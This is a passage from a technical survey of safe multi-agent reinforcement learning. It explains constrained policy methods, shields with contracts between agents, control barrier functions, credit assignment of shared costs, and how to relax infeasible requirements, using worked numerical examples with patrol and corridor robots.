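The agents update one after another in random order, and each must leave enough slack in the others' limits. If a teammate that hasn't updated yet is exactly at its limit, the agent cannot change its policy. The proof also assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the exact cost advantage of every action in every state is known. The team could not measure those values safely, since some are for actions that the current policy never takes.

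In practice, MACPO approximates the largest divergence with an average over sampled states, and the reward and cost with linear functions, so an update can break the limit. When that happens, the agent takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead uses multipliers, which it resets to zero at each update and adjusts with a fixed number of gradient steps (five in the experiments). Unlike the patrol robots' multipliers, they do not accumulate past violations.

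The experiments started from unsafe policies, so the theorem did not apply to them. The tasks included a simulated ant that had to stay at least 1.8 metres from the walls of a corridor. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both soon brought the cost close to zero. MACPO did so more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward.

### Zero violation with several objectives

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also limit expected costs, but their learner needs one policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and that policy's costs, rather than the costs of untried actions. It can then explore by sometimes using a new candidate policy and otherwise using the known one.

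Let $c$ be the limit, $c^\dagger$ the cost of the known policy and $U$ the highest cost that the candidate could have, given the data so far. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses the known policy with probability

$$\psi = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{U - c}{U - c^\dagger}\right\}.$$

With several constraints, it uses the largest of these values. Suppose the limit is 10, the known policy costs 4 and the candidate could cost up to 16. Then $\psi$ is 1/2, and the expected cost is at most $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 16 = 10$.

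In the first episode the learner has no data, so it assumes the worst case. If an episode has 20 steps with a cost of up to 1 each, $U$ is 20 and $\psi$ is 0.625. The learner therefore has a 0.375 probability of choosing actions at random throughout that episode, and the guarantee still holds.

This is possible because the guarantee applies to a policy that includes the random draw. Once the learner has drawn the candidate, the expected cost of that episode can be well above the limit. The coin-tossing robot that parked in one region had the same fault. Li and colleagues also cover "stepwise" constraints, which apply to a single time step, but these too limit an expected cost. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can have an expected cost strictly below a limit of zero, and the method cannot express a rule that robots must never collide.

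With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guarantee holds in every episode, where the designer chooses $\delta$ in advance. It fails if the designer understates the cost of the known policy. In the example, if that cost were 8 instead of 4, the expected cost could reach 12.

Li and colleagues also relax what the designer must know:

- If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the learner first repeats that policy to estimate them. With two constraints, a million episodes, $\delta = 0.01$ and the other numbers above, this takes at most about 1,800 episodes and causes no violations.
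- If the designer knows no safe policy, the learner has to find one by trial, and it may violate the constraints meanwhile. The total violation is "constant" in the sense that it does not grow with the length of training, but it need not be small. With 100 states and five actions, the search could take around 200 million episodes if every hidden factor in the bound is 1.

The learner combines the objectives into a weighted score that emphasises whichever objective is furthest below its best safe value. By varying the weights, a designer can reach every safe trade-off in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The best safe values are unknown, so the learner trains an extra policy for each objective under the same safety rule. With three objectives, it runs four trajectories per episode.

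After $T$ episodes, the loss in this score is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. One term also contains the factor $(d/(c-c^\dagger))^2$, where $d$ is the highest possible cost. If the known policy's cost is 1 below the limit instead of 6, this term is 36 times larger, and the learner needs about 1,300 times as many episodes to shrink it to the same size.

The method is designed for a single learner with several objectives. A team could use it by acting as a single agent, but the bound grows quickly with the number of joint states and actions. For five robots in six regions and 20-step episodes, the bound would be uninformative until after about $10^{18}$ episodes, even with the hidden factors set to 1. The robots would also generally have to correlate their choices to follow the final policy, because it comes from averaging occupancy measures.

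### Shields and promises between agents

A shield is a filter between the learner and the environment. It either removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. The designer computes the shield from a model before training, so it works even when the agent has learned little.

One shield for the whole team can check joint actions, but a separate shield for each robot can check only that robot's own action. In the corridor example, with both robots at speed 3 and a gap of 15 metres, the team earns the most when robot 1 accelerates and robot 2 brakes, for a total of 14. If each robot's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both must brake, and the team earns 8.

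Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recover the lost options by having the agents make promises. A contract contains one promise per agent, and each agent's shield can rely on the promises of the others. For the corridor, the possible contracts include these:

| Promise | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Highest reward |
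|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brake | Brake | 8 |
| Robot 1 brakes | Brake | Brake, hold or accelerate | 10 |
| Neither accelerates | Brake or hold | Brake or hold | 12 |
| Robot 2 brakes | Brake, hold or accelerate | Brake | 14 |

In every row, the robots can choose freely from their own lists without checking what the other has chosen. The promises may seem circular, since each robot relies on the other. Adalat and colleagues avoid a circular proof by checking the whole contract at once:

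1. Check that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement.
2. List every combination of an environment state and a record of whether the agents have kept their promises.
3. Delete each combination in which an agent has broken a promise. Also delete those from which no set of action lists, with at least one action per agent, keeps every possible next combination on the list.
4. Repeat the deletions until nothing changes. The contract passes if the starting combination remains.

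The safety guarantee uses a controlled-invariant set with one extra condition: the safe joint actions must split into a separate list for each agent. As long as each agent chooses from its own list, every possible run is safe, which is stronger than safety with probability one. This includes runs during training, because the proof allows the agents to choose from their lists in any way, including at random.

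The method computes a library of contracts before training. The learner then tries each contract for a block of episodes and gradually favours those that have recently produced the most reward. It switches only between episodes, because switching mid-episode could leave the team in a state that the new contract does not cover. The agents must agree on the current contract, but they do not need to communicate while acting if each can work out its own list from what it observes.

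In three of the six test environments, Adalat and colleagues could not build ordinary local shields for the team's requirement, because each shield has to allow for anything the other agents might do. In a warehouse task, for example, an unloaded robot may be standing in front of one that is carrying a requested shelf. No action by the unloaded robot is safe against everything the carrier might do, so its shield may permit no actions at all. In another task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways permanently unless a contract commits the other two to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

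If no contract passes, the method reports failure before training starts, so the agents don't run into the conflict while they are moving. Where ordinary shields were possible, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came closer to the results of a shielded central controller. The tests had only two or three learning agents. In one task, the search examined 12,001 candidate contracts, and 22 passed.

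The proof requires a finite model that includes every possible transition, but the model doesn't need their probabilities. If a robot's wheels can slip and the model omits this, the team may reach a state for which the shield has no list. The table of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents, even though each agent gets its own list.

### Limiting how fast agents approach danger

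Robots with continuous positions and speeds have too many states for such a table. A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. Let $b(s)$ be a safety margin that must stay at or above zero, and suppose the state changes as $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)a$, where $a$ is the action. At every moment, the action must satisfy

$$\nabla b(s)\cdot\big(f(s) + g(s)a\big) \ \ge\ -\varphi\big(b(s)\big),$$

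where $\varphi$ is an increasing function with $\varphi(0) = 0$. The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it reaches zero.

Suppose two robots must stay at least one metre apart, so $b$ is the gap minus 1, and take $\varphi(b) = 0.5b$ per second. At a gap of 5 metres, they may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second. At 3 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 1.2 metres it is 0.1.

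If both robots are set to drive forward at 1.5 metres per second when the gap is 5 metres, their closing speed would be 3 metres per second, above the limit of 2. The controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality, measured by the sum of the squared changes, which slows both robots to 1 metre per second. This optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step. Robots that act separately can each keep to half of the limit. That is safe, but a robot approaching a stationary teammate then drives at half the speed it could.

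*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) combines such programs with learning. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each agent, and a low-level policy learns the settings of the agent's quadratic program, including how steeply $\varphi$ rises. Learning can therefore make an agent more or less cautious, but the program always contains the inequality. If the constraints hold when they first apply and every program has a solution, the agents stay safe during training and deployment.

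The program may have no solution when robots control their acceleration instead of their speed. The inequality then limits how quickly the closing speed may change. At a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 2 metres per second, with the same rate of 0.5 used twice, the robots must slow their approach by at least 1 metre per second squared. If each can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared, no permitted action satisfies this, although full braking would still stop them in time. A robot with teammates approaching from both sides can also face constraints that it cannot satisfy at the same time, since backing away from one teammate brings it closer to the other.

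Even when every program has a solution, the robots may get stuck. For example, two robots that need to pass each other in a narrow corridor slow down as they approach and end up almost exactly one metre apart. The inequality holds forever, but neither robot reaches its goal.

The guarantee covers every run, not just almost every run, but it assumes that the equations are exact and time is continuous. If the two robots updated their speeds only every three seconds, they would be set to cover 6 metres before the next correction, but the gap is only 5 metres. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using robust barrier functions, which allow for errors in the model. In their simulated traffic, success and safety rates were at least 95 per cent. Some of the failures may have occurred because the simulator keeps adding vehicles at random points, where they may violate the constraints from the start.

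### Projection onto a constraint manifold

Solving a quadratic program for every agent at every step makes training slow. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace it with a direct matrix calculation. A learned policy gives each agent a nearby target every eight steps, and a fixed controller drives the agent towards it while keeping a safe distance from others. The required distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

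$$r_{ij} + d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a_{ij}},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the safety radius, $d_0$ a fixed margin, $v$ the closing speed and $a_{ij}$ the braking capacity of the two agents together. The last term is the distance they need to brake. If each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it is 1 metre at a closing speed of 2 and 4 metres at a closing speed of 4.

For each neighbour, the controller adds a slack variable $\mu$ that records how much room is left. If $h$ is the squared required distance minus the squared actual distance, safety means $h \le 0$, which is the same as $h + \mu = 0$ for some $\mu \ge 0$. The pairs of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. An agent that only moves along this surface stays safe. The controller computes

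$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; g\,J^{\dagger}(h+\mu) \;+\; B\,u_{\text{ref}},$$

where $u$ is the agent's action and $u_\mu$ changes the slack. $J$ describes how these two affect $h + \mu$, and $J^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels the drift $\psi$, which includes the movements of teammates. The second, with a gain $g > 0$, brings the agent back if it has left the surface. The third keeps only the part of the desired action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that runs along the surface. The slack can change only slowly when it is small, so agents slow their approach near danger, much as they do with a barrier function.

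Guo and colleagues estimated that 200,000 training iterations on the same graphics processor take 9.4 hours with this controller and 136.8 hours with a barrier-function controller that solves quadratic programs.

The table shows the percentage of agents that stayed safe for a whole run, followed by the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals. The first controller drives straight towards the goal, the second adds the projection, and the third also uses the learned targets.

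| Task | Goal-seeking only | With projection | With projection and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| LidarTarget | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| LidarLine | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| LinearDrone | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
| CrazyFlie | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

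The projection provides most of the safety, but agents that rely on it alone often get stuck. On LidarBicycle, it made them safer but slightly less likely to reach their goals. Learned targets help because they route the agents around one another before their filters conflict. Safety was close to 100 per cent from the start of training, while methods that used penalties or multipliers began with many violations. Policies trained with three agents remained almost perfectly safe with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

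"Almost perfectly" still falls short of the theorem, which promises safety for every agent at every moment. On LidarBicycle, about one agent in 70 violated its constraints during a run. Guo and colleagues give four reasons for the violations:

- The controller acts in discrete steps, while the proof assumes continuous time.
- Each agent considers only its nearest neighbours, and a new neighbour may already be too close when it joins the list.
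- An agent moving in two dimensions can satisfy at most two active constraints exactly. If three neighbours close in, the controller can only find a compromise.
- Agents estimate their neighbours' movements from limited observations.

Another difficulty with the proof is that it assumes agents observe one another's positions and velocities, but they also need to know one another's accelerations. The required distance depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on how hard a teammate is accelerating at that moment. Two agents that choose their accelerations at the same time cannot both know the other's in advance. The theorem also assumes that the motors are strong enough to carry out any action the formula gives.

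The equations also assume that each agent's controls move only that agent. Guo and colleagues note that the method suits navigation better than tasks with physical contact, such as carrying an object together. If two robots hold the same beam, each robot's motors also move the other, and neither can compute a safe action using only its own equations.

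## Conflicts between agents and requirements that change or cannot be met

When two robots carrying a beam hit a pillar, the team incurs one cost, even if only one of them steered the wrong way. Neither of the mechanisms described so far determines which robot should change its behaviour. When tasks compete for the team's time, as in the patrol, changing multipliers make the robots rotate between the tasks. When a constraint competes with the team's reward, its multiplier rises until the team gives up enough reward to meet the constraint. But a shared multiplier penalizes every agent equally for a violation, whoever caused it.

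### Charging agents according to their influence

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide a team's cost among its agents during training. They write the shared constraint in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for requirements over time, such as "always keep the load clear of obstacles". The cost of an episode is its worst violation. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run complete episodes and record how much each time step $t$ adds to the worst violation so far. Call this increase $\Delta c_t$.
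2. Differentiate the episode's safety margin through a model of the dynamics. This gives $z_{i,t}$, the size of the effect that a small change in agent $i$'s action at time $t$ would have on the margin.
3. Charge agent $i$
$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}.$$
4. Improve each agent's policy for the team reward minus $\lambda$ times its own charges, and update $\lambda$ using the team's undivided cost.

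Suppose three robots push a load that overlaps an obstacle by 2, 5 and 3 centimetres in successive steps. The worst violation so far rises by 2, 3 and 0 centimetres, for a total of 5. If the robots' influences at the second step are in the ratio 6 : 1 : 1, their charges for that step are 6.75, 1.125 and 1.125. These still average 3, so dividing the cost by influence does not change the total.

The agents could in principle learn from the undivided cost, because Peshkin and colleagues proved that separate gradient steps on a shared signal add up to the step a central learner would take. But each agent's signal would then include the effects of everyone else's actions, which makes it noisy. Dividing the cost can reduce this noise, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it also biases the gradient. Each agent's share depends only on the size of its influence, not its direction, so a robot pushing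 the load away from the obstacle can be assigned as much cost as one pushing it closer.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the team reached its goal without violating the constraint. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two gaps while staying in radio contact.

| Task | SafeDiSTL | Best of four versions with equal charges | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a load, one obstacle | 35.6 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
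| Pushing a load, two obstacles | 16.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Pushing a load, three obstacles | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Navigation | 43.9 | 12.0 | 32.8 |

The comparison with equal penalties is more informative than the one with MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also differs in other ways, such as training a separate network for each agent. Unequal penalties clearly help in these tasks, but the constraint limits only the average of the worst violations. Even with one obstacle, the load came too close to it in 18 per cent of episodes.

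In a third task, six regions send traffic through a shared centre that must not become too full. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as an unconstrained team, compared with 48 per cent for MACPO and 43 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. A version with equal charges completed 79 per cent and almost never exceeded the limit. The six regions probably have similar effects on the centre, so working out their individual shares would gain little.

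### Warning teammates

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) helps agents avoid incurring costs, without dividing the cost among them. Each agent predicts from its own observations whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a summary of its state, its intended movement and a signal of whether it will yield to a shared blackboard. Each of the other agents reads up to three messages, chosen from the agents whose states are most similar to its own. The risk threshold adjusts so that agents post about 5 per cent of the time. An ordinary multiplier still enforces the team's cost budget.

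On four tasks in which separate agents control a simulated robot's joints, Co2PO's best policy within the budget earned about 7 per cent more than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Its final cost averaged 12.3, against a budget of 25, but 29 to 45 per cent of its evaluation episodes exceeded the budget, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Many of these episodes probably came from earlier in training, because Co2PO took 1.6 to 2.8 million of its 3 million training steps to get within the budget, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian took 16,000.

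The risk predictions matter more than the blackboard. On one four-agent task, removing the blackboard lowered the reward from 1,468 to 1,365. Without direct training of the risk predictor, the reward fell to 566 and the final cost exceeded the budget. In two harder navigation tasks, no method brought the cost within the budget.

### Giving each agent a cap

A team can also divide a shared resource in advance. In the electricity example, equal quotas failed because some buildings needed more power than others. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025), the agents learn their quotas. Each wireless device can wait, process a task itself or send it to a shared server. If $n$ devices use the server at once, each incurs a congestion cost $d(n)$. Device $i$ has a cap $\theta_i$ on how often it may use the server.

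The method, called DCC, learns at three speeds. Each device improves its policy fastest, adjusts a multiplier for its own cap more slowly, and changes the cap itself slowest of all. While learning, a device assumes that the others use their full caps, so it replaces the actual congestion cost with

$$d\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \theta_j\Big).$$

The devices therefore only need to communicate when the caps change. A higher cap benefits device $i$ at a rate proportional to its multiplier $\lambda_i$, but adds to everyone else's congestion. Unless a cap is at one end of its range, it settles where the two effects balance:

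$$\lambda_i \ \propto\ \sum_{j \ne i} \theta_j\, d'\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne j} \theta_k\Big).$$

A device that benefits more from the server can therefore end up with a higher cap. However, the caps converge only to a local optimum, and the method does not fix the total use in advance.

Replacing the number of users with its average is exact if congestion grows linearly and the devices act independently. Otherwise it can give the devices the wrong cost. Suppose $d(n) = n^2 - 1$ and ten other devices each use the server 20 per cent of the time. The approximation gives a cost of $d(3) = 8$, but the true average is 9.6 because the cost rises disproportionately when the server is busy.

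Fox and colleagues tested DCC on toy problems, averaging over 15 runs. It did better than independent learners for every number of devices. In the larger systems, independent learners overloaded the server so badly that they would have done better never to use it. MAPPO, which uses a central critic, was competitive in small systems but fell behind in larger ones. With ten devices, it needed about six times as much training to match DCC.

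### Agents with different rewards

All these methods assume that the agents share an objective. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) studies agents with different rewards and shared constraints. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, which is the same for every agent. A cooperative team is a special case in which $\Phi$ is the team's reward. Some models of traffic congestion are also Markov potential games.

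Multipliers can fail for the same reason as at the two loading docks. In an example by Alatur and colleagues, two agents earn a reward of 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. The constraint lets them both choose action 2 at most half the time. The best independent policies earn 3.09, while a shared coin toss to decide whether both choose action 1 or both choose action 2 would earn 3.5. At the best multiplier, one solution has both agents always choose action 2, which violates the constraint.

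Their algorithm therefore avoids a team-wide multiplier. It starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent finds its best feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed, and the agent that would gain most switches to its new policy. Every resulting joint policy is feasible, and each switch raises $\Phi$ by more than $\epsilon/2$. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, $N$ agents with $H$ steps per episode reach an approximate equilibrium within $2NH/\epsilon$ rounds. For five agents, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 2,000 rounds.

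The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, which can divide a shared limit badly. Suppose factories A and B may together emit 10 units of pollution, and either could emit all 10. A earns 1 per unit and B earns 3. Every split that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, because neither factory can emit more and neither wants to emit less. If both start at 2 units, B gains more by expanding and takes the remaining 6. The factories then earn 26 in total, although they could earn 30 if A gave B its 2 units, which A holds only because it started with them. A charge of 2 per unit would make A stop emitting and leave the whole limit to B.

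A later algorithm, from *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024), lets all the agents update at once instead of taking turns. Each agent uses only its own actions and rewards, the shared state and a common cost. It improves its own reward if the estimated cost is low enough, and otherwise reduces the cost. Learning is slower, however. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 10 million, compared with 100,000 for the turn-taking method. In tests, teams of up to eight agents approximately met their constraint.

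Both algorithms need a feasible policy to start from. With a single constraint, the team can find such a policy by ignoring rewards and minimising the cost. But Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) note in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that finding any feasible point can be NP-hard, even in games without states. They prove that such games can have an equilibrium even when the set of feasible choices consists of separate pieces. Their learning method stays feasible through a penalty that grows without bound near the limits, but this penalty would tend to keep the agents in whichever piece they started in, even if another contained a better equilibrium.

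### Changing a threshold during operation

An operator can change the thresholds without retraining a policy that takes multipliers as inputs, because the thresholds affect only the multiplier updates and not what the policy learns.

In the example with two robots and three regions, each region needed a robot 30 per cent of the time. If the operator raises the threshold for region 3 from 0.3 to 0.8, then with $\eta = 0.5$ that region's multiplier rises by 0.4 after a rollout without a robot there and falls by 0.1 after a rollout with one.

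| Rollout after the change | $\lambda$ at the start | Regions with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0.15) | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0.15, 0.05) | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0.40) | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | (0, 0.15, 0.30) | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | (0.15, 0, 0.20) | 1 and 3 |
| 7 | (0, 0.15, 0.10) | 2 and 3 |
| 8 | (0.15, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 |

From rollout 3 on, the robots repeat a cycle of five rollouts. Region 3 has a robot in four of them, exactly 80 per cent of the time, and each of the other regions still has one 60 per cent of the time.

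Lowering a threshold can take longer to have an effect, because the multiplier still contains the old deficit. If a region's multiplier is 2 when the operator closes the region and sets its threshold to zero, the multiplier falls by 0.5 for each full rollout a robot spends there, so the robots could waste four rollouts on the closed region unless the operator also resets the multiplier.

The electricity controller of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues has the same flexibility and met all but the lowest of the grid limits they tested. Methods such as SafeDiSTL and Co2PO instead train a policy for one budget, so a new budget generally requires more training. Under a per-step constraint, a new safety distance also changes the safe set, so the designer has to recompute it.

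### Moved regions, new dynamics and lost robots

A patrol policy learns where the regions are. If a region moves, its multiplier rises as before, but the policy responds by sending the robots to the old location. To avoid this, a designer can give the policy the locations as inputs and vary them in training. In the navigation task of Zheng and colleagues, the obstacles, gaps and destination moved between episodes, and the agents observed their positions. In the traffic task, the rates at which vehicles could leave the centre also varied. The trained policies coped with new combinations of these conditions, but the tests drew the conditions from the same range as in training, so they do not show how the agents would handle a kind of change they had never met.

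When one robot fails, the team can neglect a region even if the remaining robot could cover all of them. Suppose robot 1 always goes to the region with the largest multiplier and robot 2 to the region with the second largest. With three regions and thresholds of 0.3, one robot could meet every threshold if travel took no time. If robot 2 fails, robot 1 does so by visiting each region a third of the time. But if robot 1 fails, robot 2 never visits the region with the largest multiplier, because that multiplier keeps growing and the region stays first in the ranking.

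Renumbering the surviving robots solves the problem for this simple rule. Trained networks have no such numbering to change, so the designer would have to include failures in training or retrain the team. Agents can sometimes cope with a different team size. The collision-avoidance policies of Guo and colleagues worked with 21 agents after training with three, but avoiding collisions does not require agents to take over one another's tasks.

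### When the requirements add up to more than the team can supply

Suppose two robots must cover each of three regions 80 per cent of the time. The thresholds add up to 2.4, but the robots can cover only two regions at a time. In every rollout, two multipliers fall by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.4, so their sum grows by

$$\eta\Big(\sum_m c_m - N\Big) = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

If the robots keep going to the regions with the largest multipliers, each region gets two thirds of a robot's time. After 1,000 rollouts, each multiplier is about 67.

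Dividing this growth per rollout by $\eta$ gives the total shortfall, here 0.4. The growth is a sign that the requirements may be impossible to meet, but not proof, because multipliers also grow if the policy is badly trained or a robot has broken down.

The ideal robots use only the ranking of the multipliers, so large values do not affect them. A trained network is less reliable. If the multipliers in training went up to 5, the network has to extrapolate after about 75 rollouts. Dividing all the multipliers by their sum would bring them back into range, but they would be almost equal. Before this division, multipliers of around 67 differ by at most 0.4, or 0.6 per cent, and the network may not respond to such small differences. Large multipliers can also make training unstable. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes this problem, in which a multiplier grows while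 a task remains unsolved, and rescales the reward and cost to keep their combination bounded.

Limiting the multipliers changes which requirement falls short. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which together exceed the robots' capacity by 0.3. Without a limit, all three multipliers eventually grow at the same rate, so every region falls short by 0.1. The regions get 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the region with the lowest threshold loses the largest fraction of its requirement.

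If the multipliers are capped at 5, they reach the cap after about 100 rollouts, and further neglect of a region can no longer raise its multiplier. The robots settle into a cycle that gives the regions 75, 75 and 50 per cent. Region 3 now gets its full share and the whole shortfall falls on the other two, although nobody chose that outcome.

### Putting a price on relaxing a requirement

NaderiAlizadeh (2024) writes in *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies With Graph Neural Networks* that enforcing the performance constraints in some wireless networks leads to "catastrophic performance". A designer may not know beforehand which thresholds are too strict. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) therefore let the learner choose the policy and the thresholds together. They build on *Resilient Constrained Learning*, in which Hounie, Ribeiro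 and Chamon (2023) adapt the requirements of machine learning systems in a similar way.

If $s_m$ is the amount by which the learner relaxes requirement $m$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,s}\ V_0(\pi) - h(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_m(\pi) \ge c_m - s_m \ \text{ for every } m.$$

The designer chooses the function $h$, which sets the price of relaxation. At the solution, for each requirement that the learner relaxes,

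$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_m} = \lambda_m.$$

The learner relaxes a requirement further when the extra reward would exceed the extra penalty for relaxing it, and tightens the requirement when the extra reward would be smaller. Ding and colleagues prove that, for a strictly convex penalty, there is exactly one point where the two balance, even if the original requirements are impossible to meet. The multipliers then settle instead of growing forever.

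For the two robots with thresholds of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the total shortfall has to be 0.3 whatever the price. The price determines how the regions share it:

| Price | Time with a robot in regions 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| $s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2$ | 80%, 80%, 40% |
| $s_1^2 + 10s_2^2 + s_3^2$ | 76%, 89%, 36% |
| $5s_1 + 5s_2 + 2s_3$ | 90%, 90%, 20% |

A quadratic penalty spreads the shortfall across requirements, because each further relaxation of a requirement adds a larger penalty than the last. A linear penalty puts as much of the shortfall as possible on the requirement with the lowest penalty per unit.

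The patrol robots already use such a penalty, although Agorio and colleagues introduced it for another reason. Their contraction keeps the robots' multipliers close together, but it also makes each multiplier settle where $\lambda_m = (\eta/\alpha)\,s_m$, which is the balance condition for a penalty of $\eta s_m^2/(2\alpha)$ on each requirement. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty is $25s_m^2$, and the multipliers in this example settle at around 5. A designer could protect one region by giving it a smaller $\alpha$.

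Setting an upper limit on a multiplier works like a linear penalty on the shortfall, with the limit as the penalty per unit. If all the limits are the same, every way of dividing a given shortfall among the regions has the same penalty, which is why the robots with a limit of 5 could give region 3 its full share at the expense of the others. Different limits would set a clear order of priority among the regions.

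The proofs of Ding and colleagues cover a single agent and rely on the best achievable reward being a concave function of the thresholds, which may not be true for a team that keeps one product policy. At the two docks, for example, independent robots can serve either dock all the time, but if they serve both equally, they can serve each only a quarter of the time. A team that uses shared multipliers to change policies together could avoid this difficulty, as it does when the requirements are feasible.

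The learner sets how far each requirement is relaxed, but the designer determines which is relaxed first by choosing the penalty for relaxing each one. A designer who sets no penalties still determines this through the step sizes, the contraction and any maximum on the multipliers. In the long run, the multipliers of unmet requirements grow at the same rate, so a region with four times another's step size has a quarter of its shortfall. The people who depend on region 3 would need to know about these settings to understand why the robots come less often than promised.
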